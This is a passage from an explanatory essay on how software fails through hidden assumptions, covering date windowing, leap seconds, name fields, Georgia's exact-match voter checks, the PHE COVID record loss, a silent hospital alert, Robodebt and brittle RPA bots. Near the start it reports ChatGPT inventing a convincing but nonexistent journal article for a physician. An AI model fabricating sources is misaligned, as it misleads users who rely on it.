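Language models now have much of the breadth that Lenat wanted. They acquired it by training on text, so he was wrong that a hand-built foundation was necessary, but their success supports his view that breadth helps. A model can flag a €1.25 invoice for a pallet of machine parts as suspicious even though no programmer wrote a rule about the price of machine parts. This support is indirect, because a trained model does not work through explicit assertions as Cyc does, and its performance can't show what a complete Cyc would have achieved.

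Broad knowledge can also worsen the second part of brittleness, a program's failure to recognise the boundary of its competence. Lenat and Marcus describe a physician who received a surprising answer from ChatGPT and asked for its source. The model named a real journal and real authors who had published in it, but the article did not exist. A program with a small database of references would have found and returned nothing, but ChatGPT had enough general knowledge of what medical references look like to invent a convincing one. The physician discovered the error only because he tried to find the article.

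## What do programs assume about dates, times and names?

Most business software needs far less knowledge than a medical expert system, but nearly all of it stores dates, times and people's names. Programmers must decide in advance what form these can take, and each decision builds an assumption into the code. The length of a field limits how many letters a surname can have, a data type limits how large a number can be, and a list of allowed characters may leave out hyphens or accents. Programmers may also give an ordinary value a special meaning, as some did when they used 9/9/99, or 9 September 1999, to mark a missing date.

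Such decisions are hard to reverse. Once a company stores years as two digits, its files, its printed forms and every other program that reads the files depend on that length. The program may run for decades after its programmers have left, and the assumption can become false without any change to the code.

### Two-digit years

Early programmers wrote years with two digits because a punched card held only 80 characters and computer memory was expensive. In 1999, a program would calculate the age of someone born in 1965 as 99 − 65 = 34, which is correct. In 2000, it would calculate 0 − 65 = −65. If the age field had no room for a minus sign, the program would store 65, and a pension system could treat a 35-year-old as old enough to retire.

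One repair was to expand every year to four digits, which meant converting the stored records and changing every program that read them. A cheaper repair, windowing, left the records alone and added a rule for guessing the century. The programmer chose a pivot, and the program read years below it as 2000s and all others as 1900s. With a pivot of 20, "19" means 2019 and "20" means 1920. Two digits can distinguish only 100 years, so this window runs from 1920 to 2019, and the repair stops working on 1 January 2020.

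A later pivot postpones that day but misreads more of the past. The programming language Python uses 69 by default:

| Digits on file | Year with a pivot of 20 | Year with a pivot of 69 |
|---|---|---|
| 19 | 2019 | 2019 |
| 20 | 1920 | 2020 |
| 22 | 1922 | 2022 |
| 60 | 1960 | 2060 |
| 69 | 1969 | 1969 |

Some programmers let the pivot move forward with the current year. This removes the expiry date, but the program can still represent only 100 years at a time.

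### Was the work before 2000 necessary?

Estimates of worldwide spending on the year 2000 problem ranged from $300 billion to $600 billion, with about $100 billion of it in the United States. Few serious failures occurred on 1 January 2000, and people soon argued about whether the money had been wasted. Sceptics pointed to countries such as Italy and Russia, which had spent much less but had hardly any more trouble. Engineers who did the work replied that they had found many faults in tests and corrected them in time. They added that the countries that started late relied less on computers and could install software that suppliers had already repaired.

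The comparison between countries suggests that some of the spending was unnecessary, but it can't show how much. The faults that people missed were real. A video shop in New York State charged a customer $91,250 because its program calculated that he had returned a film 100 years late. The program raised no error, but anyone who read the bill could see that it was wrong.

A fault in a hospital laboratory's program in Sheffield, England, was much harder to see. The program estimated pregnant women's risk of having a baby with Down's syndrome, using their ages, which it miscalculated. The laboratory sent wrong results to 154 women and told some at high risk that their risk was low. Age was only one number in the formula, so the wrong results looked like any others. The laboratory did not discover the fault until late May.

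### The repairs expire

In January 2020, cash registers in some Polish shops could not print receipts, and a wrestling video game, WWE 2K20, would not run unless players set back the clocks on their consoles. Expired date windows are a likely cause of both failures, though not the only possible one. About 14,000 parking meters in New York City stopped accepting cards because their payment software contained an explicit end date that nobody had extended. Users noticed all of these failures at once.

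Splunk, whose software collects and searches the logs of other computers, discovered a date-handling fault before it took effect. The software recognised two-digit years only up to 19. In late 2019, Splunk warned its customers that unpatched systems would file new records under the wrong time from 1 January 2020. A security team searching for the day's events could then have received an incomplete list with no error message.

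The next large failure of this type came from a number that was too big. Microsoft's Exchange Server handles email for organisations that run their own mail systems, and its malware scanner gave each update a number that began with the date. The first update for 1 January 2022 was 2201010001. Anderson explains in *Patch Released to Fix Year 2022 Bug in Microsoft Exchange* that the program tried to store this as a signed 32-bit integer, which can be no larger than 2,147,483,647. The format could therefore work only until the end of 2021, which anyone could have calculated when Microsoft chose it.

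The scanner crashed at midnight and email piled up in queues. Microsoft's *Email Stuck in Exchange On-premises Transport Queues* (2022) shows the error the servers logged, "Can't convert '2201010001' to long." The error was specific and easy to notice for an administrator reading the log on New Year's Day, but everyone else saw only an inbox with no new messages, which is normal on a holiday. One administrator commented under the announcement that staff had returned from vacation to find no email since 1 January.

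The older Exchange 2013 received the same number without crashing and kept delivering email. But Microsoft told administrators that the scanner would stop receiving updates unless they returned it to a number beginning with 21. On 11 January, Microsoft added that an automatic mechanism should have corrected these servers by then.

Microsoft fixed the problem by numbering new updates from 2112330001, which would mean 33 December 2021. This leaves about 35 million numbers below the limit. As with windowing, Microsoft kept the old storage format and changed the meaning of the digits, so any other program that read them as a date would now fail. The company told customers not to worry about the impossible date and said it would have to work on the numbering in the longer term.

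A program can also misread the birth date of an unusually old person, even when no expiry date is near. In 2024 the BBC reported that American Airlines kept treating Patricia, a 101-year-old passenger, as a one-year-old. According to the extract in Slashdot's *Airline Ticketing System Keeps Mistaking a 101-Year-Old Woman for a 1-Year-Old*, the airport's computer system could not process a birth date in 1922 and used 2022 instead. A system that stores two-digit years and uses a window to choose the century would produce this result, though the cause may have been different.

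The program raised no alarm because one-year-olds do fly. On one occasion, staff had no transport ready for Patricia inside the terminal because they expected a baby. The US radio station KRMG reported that the cabin crew noticed the mistake on another trip, for which her daughter had bought two adult tickets. The adult ticket therefore contradicted the age in the booking, but evidently no rule compared them, just as MYCIN had no rule against a male patient having an amniotic fluid sample.

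### Seconds that programs did not expect

Many programs assume that every minute has 60 seconds and that time only moves forwards. Coordinated Universal Time (UTC), the basis of civil time everywhere, follows atomic clocks, but the Earth does not turn at a constant rate. Explaining Science's *The Quiet Demise of the Leap Second* (2026) reports that the average solar day over the past 20 years was about 0.6 milliseconds longer than 24 hours, which adds up to a second every four or five years. Since 1972 timekeepers have occasionally added a leap second at the end of June or December to keep UTC within 0.9 seconds of the Earth's rotation. They have added 27, most recently on 31 December 2016.

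An official clock shows a leap second as 23:59:60. Most computers count the seconds since the start of 1970 and allow exactly 86,400 for each day, which leaves no number for the extra one. Many therefore count the last second of the day twice. If a program reads the clock once before the repeat begins and once after, the second reading can show an earlier time than the first.

On 30 June 2012 the Linux operating system repeated one second to account for a leap second, but the part of Linux that wakes sleeping programs missed the correction and ran one second ahead. Programs that tried to sleep for a fraction of a second woke immediately and tried again, thousands of times, so processors ran at full load. The website Reddit crashed. The Chinese news report *国际计量大会决定取消闰秒* (许, 2026) says the leap second also disrupted the Australian airline Qantas's booking system and stranded passengers. Power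 consumption at the German hosting company Hetzner rose by about a megawatt. The failure was obvious, but the symptoms gave little hint of the cause. On many machines, administrators could fix the problem by setting the clock to the time it already showed.

Cloudflare's failure at the next leap second but one began silently. Cloudflare runs a large part of the internet's domain name system (DNS), which translates the names of websites into network addresses. Graham-Cumming, in *How and why the leap second affected Cloudflare DNS*, traces what happened at midnight UTC on 1 January 2017:

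1. The DNS program timed each of its internal servers by subtracting the time of a request from the time of the reply.
2. Replies normally took a few milliseconds. If the clock went back a second in between, the result was almost −1 second.
3. The program accepted the negative time and averaged it with other measurements. After several such results the average fell below zero.
4. To choose a server, the program passed the average to a standard function that picks a random number below a given limit. This function stops with an error if the limit is negative.

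The failure became visible only at the fourth step, because a general-purpose function contained its own check. Without that check, the program might have kept choosing servers badly. At the peak, about 0.2 percent of DNS queries to Cloudflare failed. Engineers began work within ten minutes, corrected the worst-affected machines in about 90 minutes and finished the worldwide repair at 06:45. The repair changed a single character. Graham-Cumming says the root cause was a belief that time cannot go backwards. The programming language, Go, offered no clock that was guaranteed never to go backwards, although its developers added one later that year.

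On 15 October 2026 the General Conference on Weights and Measures, the intergovernmental body for units of measurement, voted to end leap seconds from 20 May 2027. Whitt (2026), in *No more leap seconds! Timekeeping is officially changing*, reports that UTC may then drift up to an hour from solar time, which will probably take centuries. In 2022 the conference had planned to make the change by 2035. The Earth's rotation has since sped up, and the resolution put the chance that timekeepers would have to remove a second by 2035 at 30 percent. They have never removed one, and Darryl Veitch, a timing researcher in Sydney quoted in Slashdot's *World's Timekeepers Vote to Eliminate the Leap Second* (2026), points out that nobody has ever tested software on a real case.

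So the conference has changed the time standard to match what many programmers had wrongly assumed about it. The change makes another assumption false, that the gap between UTC and solar time stays under a second. The US radio time signal WWVB broadcasts that gap as a single digit, in tenths of a second, so it can't represent a gap of a full second. Programmers still can't rely on time moving only forwards, because a computer's clock can jump back when someone corrects it.

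### Names that do not fit

In 2010, a computer system rejected Graham-Cumming's surname for containing invalid characters. McKenzie (2010), a programmer living in Japan, responded with a list of 40 false assumptions about names, including that everyone has a family name, that names never change, that they fit within a certain length, and that people write them in ASCII, a character set without accented letters. McKenzie answers to any of six versions of his full name, and many systems accept none of them. Shine Solutions' *Falsehoods Programmers Believe About Names* (2018) found that little had changed and that online forms still required a first and a last name, in that order.

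When a form rejects a customer's name, the customer sees the error, but the company often doesn't. Customers who give up on the form never get into the database, so the company's records contain only people whose names the form accepted.

Other systems accept the name and alter it. A Hawaiian woman, Janice Keihanaikukauakahihuliheekahaunaele, received a driving licence without her first name or the last letter of her surname because the field was too short. She noticed the error, but the state lengthened the field only in 2013, after a police officer had questioned her about the licence and she had gone to the press. Applicants with a single name are told to enter "FNU", for "first name unknown", as their given name on US visa forms. Systems that later receive the data treat this placeholder as a real name, and banks and employers address some people as Fnu.

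The surname Null can be mistaken for a missing value. Databases use null to mark missing information, and carelessly written code can confuse it with the text "Null". A form may then reject Ms Null's surname as blank. In *Wrong things that programmers believe, a curated list*, an online discussion, an anonymous programmer recalls a page that crashed because of a customer named John Null. The same confusion can also cause silent failures. Joseph Tartaro, a Californian security researcher, chose NULL for his car's number plate and received about $12,000 in other people's parking fines, apparently because a processing company's database matched his plate to tickets with no plate recorded. Each ticket looked valid, and only Tartaro had a reason to object.

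Strict rules about names can be useful. A commenter in *LWers try to figure things out from relatively simple principles*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, argues that most digits in a name field are probably typing errors, so a rule against digits may prevent more mistakes than it causes. This is a reasonable argument for asking users to confirm an unusual name, but a weaker one for refusing it, because the few people with such names then cannot submit the form. Sometimes a court decides the matter, as in 2019, when one in Brussels ordered a bank to spell a customer's name with its accent, although the bank objected that its 1995 computer system could not do so.

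### Exact matching in Georgia

Two of McKenzie's assumptions are that different systems hold the same name for the same person, and that two people typing the same name will enter identical text. The US state of Georgia relied on both when it checked voter registrations. *Fair Fight Action, Inc. v. Raffensperger* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Georgia, 2021) describes the process. Every night a program compared paper applications with the state's driving licence records on first name, last name, date of birth, licence number and social security number. For applicants without a licence, it used federal social security records instead. Federal law required a comparison but did not say what to do about a mismatch. Georgia put applications with a mismatch on hold, and eventually rejected them if the applicant did not resolve it.

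Kenneth Mayer, an expert for the groups suing the state, wrote that an apostrophe, a space, a misplaced hyphen, a single wrong letter or an official's typing error could cause a mismatch. Naturalised citizens could also fail because licence records might still list them as foreigners, since nobody has to update a licence after naturalisation. The general counsel of the state office that ran the system called the error rate of the social security comparison "pretty ridiculous" and thought it was 20 or 30 percent.

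Georgia cancelled almost 35,000 applications under this policy between July 2013 and July 2016, according to *Lawsuit ends Georgia's onerous voter registration rules as other states consider them* (Sturgis, 2017). Black applicants submitted 63.6 percent of these and white applicants 13.6 percent. In October 2018, a month before an election, about 53,000 applications were on hold. An Associated Press analysis reported by NBC Boston found that nearly 70 percent of them came from Black applicants. Black people made up 32 percent of the state's population, according to Quartz's *The simple, troubling math of Georgia’s voter registration freeze*.

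These figures include mismatches that the program flagged correctly. Mayer was certain that it had flagged some people wrongly but could not say how many. The figures also don't show that names caused the whole racial difference. According to a Reuters report quoted by Election Law Blog, both sides agreed that Black applicants used paper forms more often and that paper leads to more errors than online registration. They disagreed about whether applicants or officials made those errors.

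The practical harm is also uncertain. PolitiFact reported that people on hold could still vote if they showed photo identification at the polling place, although the groups suing the state disputed whether they could do so without further difficulty. A 2019 law made most mismatched applicants active voters, but they still had to show identification. ProPublica's *Nearly 47,000 Voter Registrations Still Flagged Under Georgia’s “Exact Match” Law* counted those still in that position around the 2020 election. After a trial in 2022, the court ruled the practice lawful.

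Georgia's program was designed to make failures visible. It flagged each mismatch, and the state was supposed to write to the applicant. But the failure was still silent for some applicants. The court's 2021 order cites evidence that some people learned of the problem only when they phoned an election office, and one applicant told the Associated Press, in a story quoted by Election Law Blog, that she never saw a notice. The public learned the scale of the problem in 2018 largely because journalists requested the state's records.

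### Assumptions with and without an expiry date

An assumption is much easier to fix when programmers know the date it will fail. Before 2000, companies could set a test computer's clock forward and see which programs failed. They could also justify the cost, because every customer would be affected on the same day. Programmers now have a similar deadline at 03:14:07 UTC on 19 January 2038, when computers that store the seconds since 1970 in a signed 32-bit integer will reach 2,147,483,647, the limit that stopped Exchange.

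Even when the date a program will fail is predictable, someone has to work it out and act on it to prevent the failure. Splunk did this in time, but Microsoft didn't. New York's parking meters failed on a date written into their software. Programs also failed at the twenty-seventh leap second, although timekeepers had announced each leap second about six months ahead.

Assumptions about people do not fail on a set date. A name field may work for years until a customer's name is too long for it, and it will still work for everyone else. The company then has little reason to pay for a repair, and its staff may regard the customer as the problem. The airline's error with Patricia is of this kind, even though it involves a date, because it depends on how long people live. The error will become more common as more people live past 100.

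Programmers can rely less on such assumptions by storing a full name in one text field, identifying people by number instead of name, and having a person review near matches. They can also test a system with the names on McKenzie's list, though he warns that it is far from complete.

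## Why do some systems stop on bad input while others return wrong results?

The outcome depends on whether anything checks the assumption at the point where it fails, and on what the code does after the check. Microsoft's email servers stopped on New Year's Day 2022 because the code that converted a number happened to limit its size. The airline's program had no rule that compared Patricia's age with her adult ticket, so it continued and listed her as a baby.

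### Four responses to one reading

Many blood glucose meters show "HI" instead of a number when a patient's blood sugar is higher than the meter can measure. Suppose a program on a hospital ward collects these readings and warns a nurse about any value above 300 or below 70 milligrams per decilitre. Its author expected only numbers. A patient's last reading was 180, and now the program receives "HI".

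| What the code does | Value it records | What the nurse sees |
|---|---|---|
| Stops | none | An error message, and no new readings for anyone on the ward |
| Substitutes a default, here the last good reading | 180 | Nothing unusual |
| Skips the reading | none | Nothing unusual |
| Coerces the text into a number | 0 | A warning that blood sugar is dangerously low |

Coercion means converting a value to the type the program expects. Some programming languages and databases convert text without digits to zero, which here triggers an alarm for the opposite of the patient's condition. A nurse would probably repeat the test before acting on it. Substituting a default value or skipping the reading is more dangerous, because neither gives anyone a reason to check.

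Skipping a bad reading or repeating the last value would be harmless in a program that charts the week's average temperatures. But programmers often choose a response without thinking about a particular input. They may accept a library's default, or write a general instruction to carry on after any error, which also covers errors they never thought of. If the program passes "HI" to a language model, the model may also turn the error into plausible text.

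The program could also put the reading in an exception queue, a list of cases that a process leaves to people because its rules do not cover them. The other patients' readings then keep arriving while a nurse looks at this one. This has most of the advantages of both stopping and carrying on, if somebody works through the queue in time.

### Stopping early and accepting liberally

Designers of fault-tolerant computers call a component "fail-stop" if, when it fails, it halts before passing on a wrong result and other components can detect that it has halted. Programmers use "fail-fast" for the related practice of checking each assumption as early as possible and reporting an error at once. Cloudflare's DNS program did not fail fast. A check straight after the subtraction would have kept the negative time out of the averages and pointed engineers to the clock.

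When a program fails fast, one bad record can hold up thousands of good ones. In the invoice example, the programmer made the program skip rows because runs were halting.

Internet engineers, by contrast, long followed the robustness principle, which is to "be conservative in what you send, and liberal in what you accept". Jon Postel wrote it into an early internet standard in 1980, when different teams were writing software from the same imprecise specifications and a little tolerance allowed their computers to communicate. Web browsers apply the principle when they display a badly written page by guessing what its author meant. Software that reads faulty input in this way is called a tolerant parser.

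In *Maintaining Robust Protocols*, an Internet Architecture Board document, Thomson and Schinazi (2023) criticise the robustness principle for its effects over time. If receivers accept a faulty message, its sender has no sign of the fault and no reason to correct it. Other programmers copy the fault or write code to allow for it. Eventually any new program has to handle it too, which makes it part of the standard in practice. Thomson and Schinazi want engineers to keep specifications up to date, and think fatal errors can be a useful response to undefined behaviour because they give prompt feedback to whoever caused it. They accept that some readings of the principle have helped the internet.

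Their remedy works only if the sender can change the input. A company that processes invoices can't make every supplier adopt its number format, and a shop that rejects an unusual surname loses a customer. But a program can tolerate some variation without guessing. It can safely ignore a space after an amount because, unlike the dot in "1.250", the space does not affect the meaning.

### A stop that destroyed a rocket

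Stopping is safe only if whatever depends on the system can do without it for a while. On 4 June 1996, the first Ariane 5 rocket, flight 501, veered off course and broke up less than 40 seconds after its main engine ignited. The Ariane 501 Inquiry Board (1996) traced the loss to software reused from Ariane 4 in the inertial reference system, which measures a rocket's position and movement.

The software in Ariane 5's inertial reference unit converted a 64-bit number related to horizontal velocity into a 16-bit integer, which can be no larger than 32,767. Ariane 5 gained horizontal speed much faster than Ariane 4, so the number exceeded the limit. The conversion raised an error, and the unit shut down as its specification required. The backup unit ran the same software, so it had already shut down for the same reason a fraction of a second earlier. The main computer then read the failed unit's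 diagnostic message as flight data and swung the engine nozzles as far as they would go.

The unit signalled its failure and stopped, but the next computer did not detect the stop and acted on a wrong value. The shutdown rule came from a habit of planning for random hardware faults. Switching to a backup works well for those faults, but it does not help when both units share a design error. The calculation that failed served no purpose after lift-off.

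ESA's *The Inquiry Board's Recommendations* advises that no sensor should stop sending "best-effort data". This is close to the opposite of fail-stop, and it is sensible for a rocket in flight, which needs some estimate of its position at every moment. Fail-stop is more practical in an accounts department, where work can wait a few days.

### England's missing COVID-19 cases

In September 2020, laboratories in England sent the results of COVID-19 tests as text files to Public Health England (PHE), then the national public health agency. According to The Conversation's *Why you should never use Excel to count coronavirus cases*, PHE loaded them into Excel templates before passing them to a central system. The templates used XLS, an old file format that limits a sheet to 65,536 rows. Each case took up several dozen rows, so a template was full after about 1,400 cases, and the process left out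 the rest.

Accounts of the mechanism differ slightly. Fetzer and Graeber (*Does Contact Tracing Work?*, 2020) also describe case information cut off at the row limit. Findlater, Pierotti and colleagues (*Evaluating the impact on health outcomes of an event that resulted in a delay*, 2023) write that some files failed to import. Either way, a growing epidemic pushed the files past a fixed limit, and the automated process kept running.

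PHE found the problem overnight on Friday 2 October, a week after the first losses. Public Health England's *PHE statement on delayed reporting of COVID-19 cases* (2020) puts the number of missing cases at 15,841, over 75 percent of which were due to be reported in the last three days. Staff had passed them all to the contact tracers by one o'clock that morning. The people who tested positive had received their results as usual, so they had no reason to complain. The delay harmed their recent contacts, an estimated 48,000 people, who could not know that a contact tracer should already have called them.

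How much harm this did is disputed. Fetzer and Graeber treated the loss as a natural experiment, because chance had left some areas with many more delayed cases than others. They compared infections and deaths across 315 local areas before and after the error, and estimated that it led to between 126,836 and 185,188 additional infections and between 1,521 and 2,049 additional deaths. They warn against taking these figures at face value, since infections spread between areas and do not grow linearly. Their later journal version, *Measuring the scientific effectiveness of contact tracing* (2021), instead reports that proper tracing was associated with 63 percent fewer subsequent infections and 66 percent fewer deaths over six weeks, relative to the cases that the system had at first missed.

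Findlater and colleagues followed individual people instead of areas. They compared 15,285 of the delayed cases with 43,742 others from community test sites in the same period. Tracing took a median of six days from the test for the delayed cases and three days for the others. The delay posed the greatest risk to people who met the contacts before anyone told those contacts to isolate. Of these people, 5.8 percent caught the virus with a delay and 5.7 percent without one. Outside the household, the figures were 7.9 and 5.9 percent. Hospital admissions were almost the same, and deaths were too rare to show a small difference.

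This method includes only contacts named to a tracer, so it can miss events where one person infected many strangers. The comparison of areas includes those infections, but it may also pick up other reasons the epidemic grew faster in some places, although Fetzer and Graeber controlled for more than 50 local characteristics. Their lower estimate is about eight extra infections per delayed case. Because the delay changed infection rates among known contacts so little, most of those infections would have to come from chains that began with people nobody had named. Some extra infections are likely, but 1,500 deaths looks too high to state as a fact.

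### A hospital alert that stopped firing

Amiodarone, a drug for irregular heartbeat, can damage the thyroid. The patient record software at Brigham and Women's Hospital in Boston had a rule that reminded physicians to order a yearly thyroid test for anyone who had taken the drug long enough. In 2009 the hospital's drug dictionary gave amiodarone a new internal code, but nobody updated the rule, so it kept checking for the old code.

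For a patient with a new prescription, the rule searched the medication list for the old code, did not find it and gave no reminder. That is the correct result for a patient who does not take amiodarone, as nearly all patients do not, so the software had no error to report. Patients with older prescriptions still had the old code on their records, so the number of reminders fell gradually as new patients replaced them, instead of dropping to zero on one day.

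The failure lasted more than three years. ThinkReliability's *EHR Alert Failure*, a diagram of its causes, records that the hospital noticed and corrected it in February 2013. The reminder had failed to appear while a member of the research team that later studied the case was demonstrating the software. Physicians could order the test without a reminder, so the number of patients who missed the test because of the fault is unknown.

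*Analysis of clinical decision support system malfunctions* (Wright, Hickman and colleagues, 2016) investigated this case and three others at the hospital. The other three resulted from a changed code for a laboratory test, an accidental edit to a rule, and a programming error. The team concluded that alerts that fail to fire are particularly hard to detect. A physician annoyed by an unnecessary alert may report it, but when an alert fails to fire, no one receives anything to report.

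The team also surveyed 29 chief medical information officers, the physicians in charge of clinical software at hospitals. Health Data Management's *Malfunctions are common with clinical decision support systems* reports that 93 percent had experienced at least one malfunction and two-thirds had at least one a year. Upgrades of the record software were mentioned as a cause by 62 percent, and changed codes or data fields by the same share, according to Healthcare IT News' *Clinical decision support malfunctions are widespread and persistent, AMIA says*. The sample is small, and officers with bad experiences may have been more likely to respond. But respondents could report only malfunctions that somebody had found.

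Similar faults continued to appear in other hospitals' systems. *Clinical decision support malfunctions related to medication routes* (Wright, Nelson and colleagues, 2022) describes nine that involved the way a patient takes a drug, such as by mouth or as a cream. Some produced false alerts, and others suppressed alerts that patients needed. A common cause was a list that included routes by which a drug does not reach the rest of the body.

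### Robodebt: correct data and a false rule

Australia's welfare agency, now called Services Australia, pays unemployment and other benefits every fortnight, and the amount depends on what the recipient earned in that fortnight. The tax office records what employers paid each person over a year. From 2015, under a scheme that became known as Robodebt, the agency automatically compared the tax records with the earnings recipients had reported to it. If they did not match, it wrote to the recipient to ask why. When recipients did not reply, or could not produce payslips that might be years old, the program divided their earnings evenly across the fortnights and calculated a debt from the average.

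Take someone who earns A$1,000 a fortnight for 13 fortnights, loses the job, and has no earnings for the next 13. This person claims a benefit only in the second half of the year and correctly reports an income of zero. The year's earnings are A$13,000, and dividing by 26 gives A$500 a fortnight. To keep the arithmetic simple, suppose the full benefit is A$500 and falls by 50 cents for every dollar of income above A$100. (The real rates were more complicated.)

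| Each fortnight | Fortnights 1 to 13 | Fortnights 14 to 26 |
|---|---|---|
| Actual earnings | A$1,000 | A$0 |
| Benefit received | none | A$500 |
| Earnings after averaging | A$500 | A$500 |
| Benefit due on averaged earnings | none claimed | A$300 |
| Alleged overpayment | none | A$200 |

The program sends a bill for A$2,600 (13 × A$200) to someone who owes nothing. Averaging also understates earnings in the first half of the year, but this does not offset the error because the person received no benefit then.

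Averaging gives the right answer for a person who earns the same amount every fortnight, so a test on steady earners would have passed every time. But the rule was least accurate for the people the agency applied it to, who received benefits for part of a year, often because their work was casual or seasonal or because they had just lost it.

The program did not flag these debts as doubtful, but recipients objected, publicly and in large numbers from late 2016. From 2017, members of the tribunal that hears welfare appeals found that averages alone could not prove a debt. The agency continued until November 2019, when a recipient's court case forced the government to concede that such a debt was unlawful. Lawyers in the department responsible for welfare policy had given much the same advice in 2014, before the scheme began.

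In July 2023, a Royal Commission, Australia's most powerful form of public inquiry, called Robodebt a "crude and cruel" mechanism that was neither fair nor legal. It found that the proposal had reached cabinet ministers without the warning about its legality. The commission also criticised officials for giving "little thought" to how the scheme would affect recipients, according to The Daily Aus' *Govt makes $475 million settlement for Robodebt victims*. These findings concern people more than software. Even if a programmer had written the averaging step without any mistake, officials who knew that the law did not support it would still have been responsible for its use.

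Compensation is still under way. Services Australia's *New robodebt class action settlement* states that group members received about A$112 million in 2022 under the original settlement, and that the Federal Court approved a further A$475 million on 23 June 2026. About 125,000 people had registered, according to Deniliquin Pastoral Times' *Australia's biggest class action settlement approved*, so the A$475 million averages A$3,800 each. Legal and administrative costs bring the new settlement to A$548.5 million. AAP's *Australia's biggest class action settlement approved* puts the total cost of Robodebt to the government at more than A$2.4 billion and reports that some victims went without food or died by suicide. The law firm Gordon Legal is to make the new payments, which were expected to begin before the end of 2026, according to the Department of Social Services' *Robodebt compensation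 payments to be exempt from tax, recovery arrangements and income testing*.

### Who noticed, and how soon

| Failure | How long it lasted | Who noticed |
|---|---|---|
| COVID-19 records | About a week in 2020 | Staff at PHE |
| Thyroid reminder | More than three years, from 2009 to 2013 | A researcher, by chance |
| Robodebt | Over four years, from 2015 to November 2019 | Recipients, years before the agency stopped |

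PHE's failure was the easiest to find because the missing records still existed in the laboratories' files and the public was following the daily totals. The hospital had no list of the reminders that physicians should have received, and nobody was counting them. People who received Robodebt letters could see that the letters were wrong, but they had to prove it one case at a time, and the agency could settle or cancel a single debt without changing the rule.

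Input validation means checking data before using it, for example for missing fields, impossible dates or unknown codes. It could have prevented the loss of the COVID-19 records. The file format's limit of 65,536 rows was published, and a program can count the rows in a text file before loading it. One line of code could have stopped any file over the limit or split it in two. PHE's quick repair was to split large files.

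The new amiodarone code would have passed such a check because it was a valid entry in the dictionary. The rule was out of date. A different check could have found the mismatch by looking up every code in the rules and reporting any that the dictionary no longer uses.

Checking the inputs could not have exposed the fault in Robodebt. The A$13,000 and the dates of the benefit payments were correct and came from reliable sources. Validation compares data with the programmers' idea of acceptable data, but the mistake was a separate assumption, that yearly earnings show what somebody earned in a given fortnight. Only payslips or bank records contain that information. Without them, the program could have abstained, passing the case on instead of guessing. Staff would then have had to request the records from employers, as the agency had often done before, and much of the expected saving depended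 on avoiding that work.

### Checks on what comes out

Since nobody can validate against every false assumption, engineers and auditors also check results. They have four common methods:

- A reconciliation total compares a count or sum at the start of a process with the same figure at the end. Accountants used such totals long before computers.
- A range check flags values outside set limits, such as an age of 130.
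- A canary case is an invented input with a known correct answer, which staff send through the live system regularly.
- Volume monitoring tracks how many results a system produces and alerts someone when the number changes unexpectedly.

Each would have performed very differently in the three cases.

| Check | COVID-19 records | Thyroid reminder | Robodebt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reconciliation total | Finds the loss on the first day | Has no expected total to compare | Passes, since 26 × A$500 = A$13,000 |
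| Range check | Finds it if someone has entered the row limit | Passes | Passes |
| Canary case | Misses it unless the test file is too large | Finds it if the invented patient has a new prescription | Finds it if the invented earnings are uneven |
| Volume monitoring | Probably misses it | Finds a slow decline eventually | Shows a sharp rise, as planned |

Reconciliation is the strongest of these checks against missing records, but it cannot detect a wrong rule that preserves the total, as averaging always does. An auditor who added up the 26 fortnights would have got exactly the tax office's figure and might have taken this as evidence that the program worked.

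Volume monitoring that compared each day's cases with the previous week's would not have alerted PHE to the missing records, because the epidemic was growing fast enough to hide the loss. Strathspey Herald's *Failure to record thousands of confirmed Covid-19 cases branded shambolic* reports a total of 6,968 for 2 October, with 4,786 cases missing. That is about 40 percent of the day's cases, but the remaining total was still high for that autumn. An independent estimate, such as the number of positive results the laboratories had issued, would have shown the gap, but checking against it is a form of reconciliation rather than volume monitoring.

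With Robodebt the volume did change, as the agency went from sending about 20,000 letters a year about such discrepancies to about 20,000 a week in 2016. Officials had designed the scheme to find more debts, so a rise looked like success. It would have been more useful to track the share of debts that the agency reduced or cancelled once a recipient produced payslips. A high share would have been evidence against the averaging rule itself.

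Canary cases can test a rule as well as the data, so they are the only method in the table that could have exposed the fault in Robodebt. But someone has to think of inventing a case with uneven earnings, and a person who assumed steady pay would probably have invented a steady earner. Hospitals can reduce this problem by basing canary cases on real events. After the thyroid reminder failed, staff could keep an invented patient on amiodarone in the system and renew the prescription after every change to the drug dictionary. To find faults that nobody has imagined, an agency can have people work out a random sample of cases from the original documents, without seeing the program's answers. This is slow and expensive, but checking a few hundred benefit cases against payslips would have shown that the averages were often wrong.

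## How do process-automation bots break when screens and formats change?

The programs described so far read their data from files and databases. A robotic process automation (RPA) bot reads its data from screens meant for people, and the owner of a screen can move a button or add a column without knowing that a bot depends on it.

### Why organisations automate screens

Programs usually exchange data through an application programming interface (API), a set of commands that other programs can use. Wornow, Narayan and colleagues (2024) point out in *Automating the Enterprise with Foundation Models* that many business tasks have no API, and that some run in desktop or virtualised software that another program can observe only as a picture. Staff then have to copy data between screens by hand.

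An RPA bot does this copying through the same screens. *A Nascent Taxonomy of Machine Learning in Intelligent Robotic Process Automation* (2025) describes the approach as "outside-in" because the bot builds on an organisation's existing systems without altering them. Office staff can often assemble a bot as a flowchart, without a separate IT project. RPA is attractive where replacing an old program would take years, but the bot depends on details of the existing systems that nobody has committed to keeping the same.

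### How a bot finds a button

The oldest tools recorded the position of each mouse click. Stocco, Leotta and colleagues (2014), in *PESTO*, describe these scripts as tightly coupled to the screen resolution and to the window's position and size during recording. If a button moves, the bot still clicks the old position, hitting whatever is there now.

Other tools store a small picture of the button, compare it with each part of a screenshot and choose the closest match. Stocco, Yandrapally and Mesbah (2018), in *Visual Web Test Repair*, found that this method is poor at detecting when the button is missing. Requiring a closer match did not reliably solve this, so they added a second method that looks for distinctive points in the picture and requires at least 70 percent of them to appear on the screen.

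Most current tools find elements using selectors, which are stored descriptions of those elements. *Why Do Record/Replay Tests of Web Applications Break?* (Hammoudi, 2016) divides selectors into two groups. Some use an element's visible text or its attributes, such as its id. Others use the structure of the page. A web page is a tree in which, for example, a table contains rows and each row contains cells, and a selector can use the path to the element through this tree or the element's place in a list.

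### One bot and three changes

Suppose a company's bot copies unpaid balances from a sales website into reminder letters. For Dahl's letter, it clicks the button with the text "Search" and reads the second cell of the third row in a table that lists Abbott with €410, Brandt with €95 and Dahl with €1,200. The bot finds the button and the cell with the selectors `//button[text()="Search"]` and `//tbody/tr[3]/td[2]`, written in XPath, a language for describing places in a page.

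| Change to the website | What the selector finds | What the bot does |
|---|---|---|
| The button's text becomes "Find" | Nothing | Stops with an error |
| A new customer, Costa, appears between Brandt and Dahl | Costa's balance, €60 | Asks Dahl for €60 |
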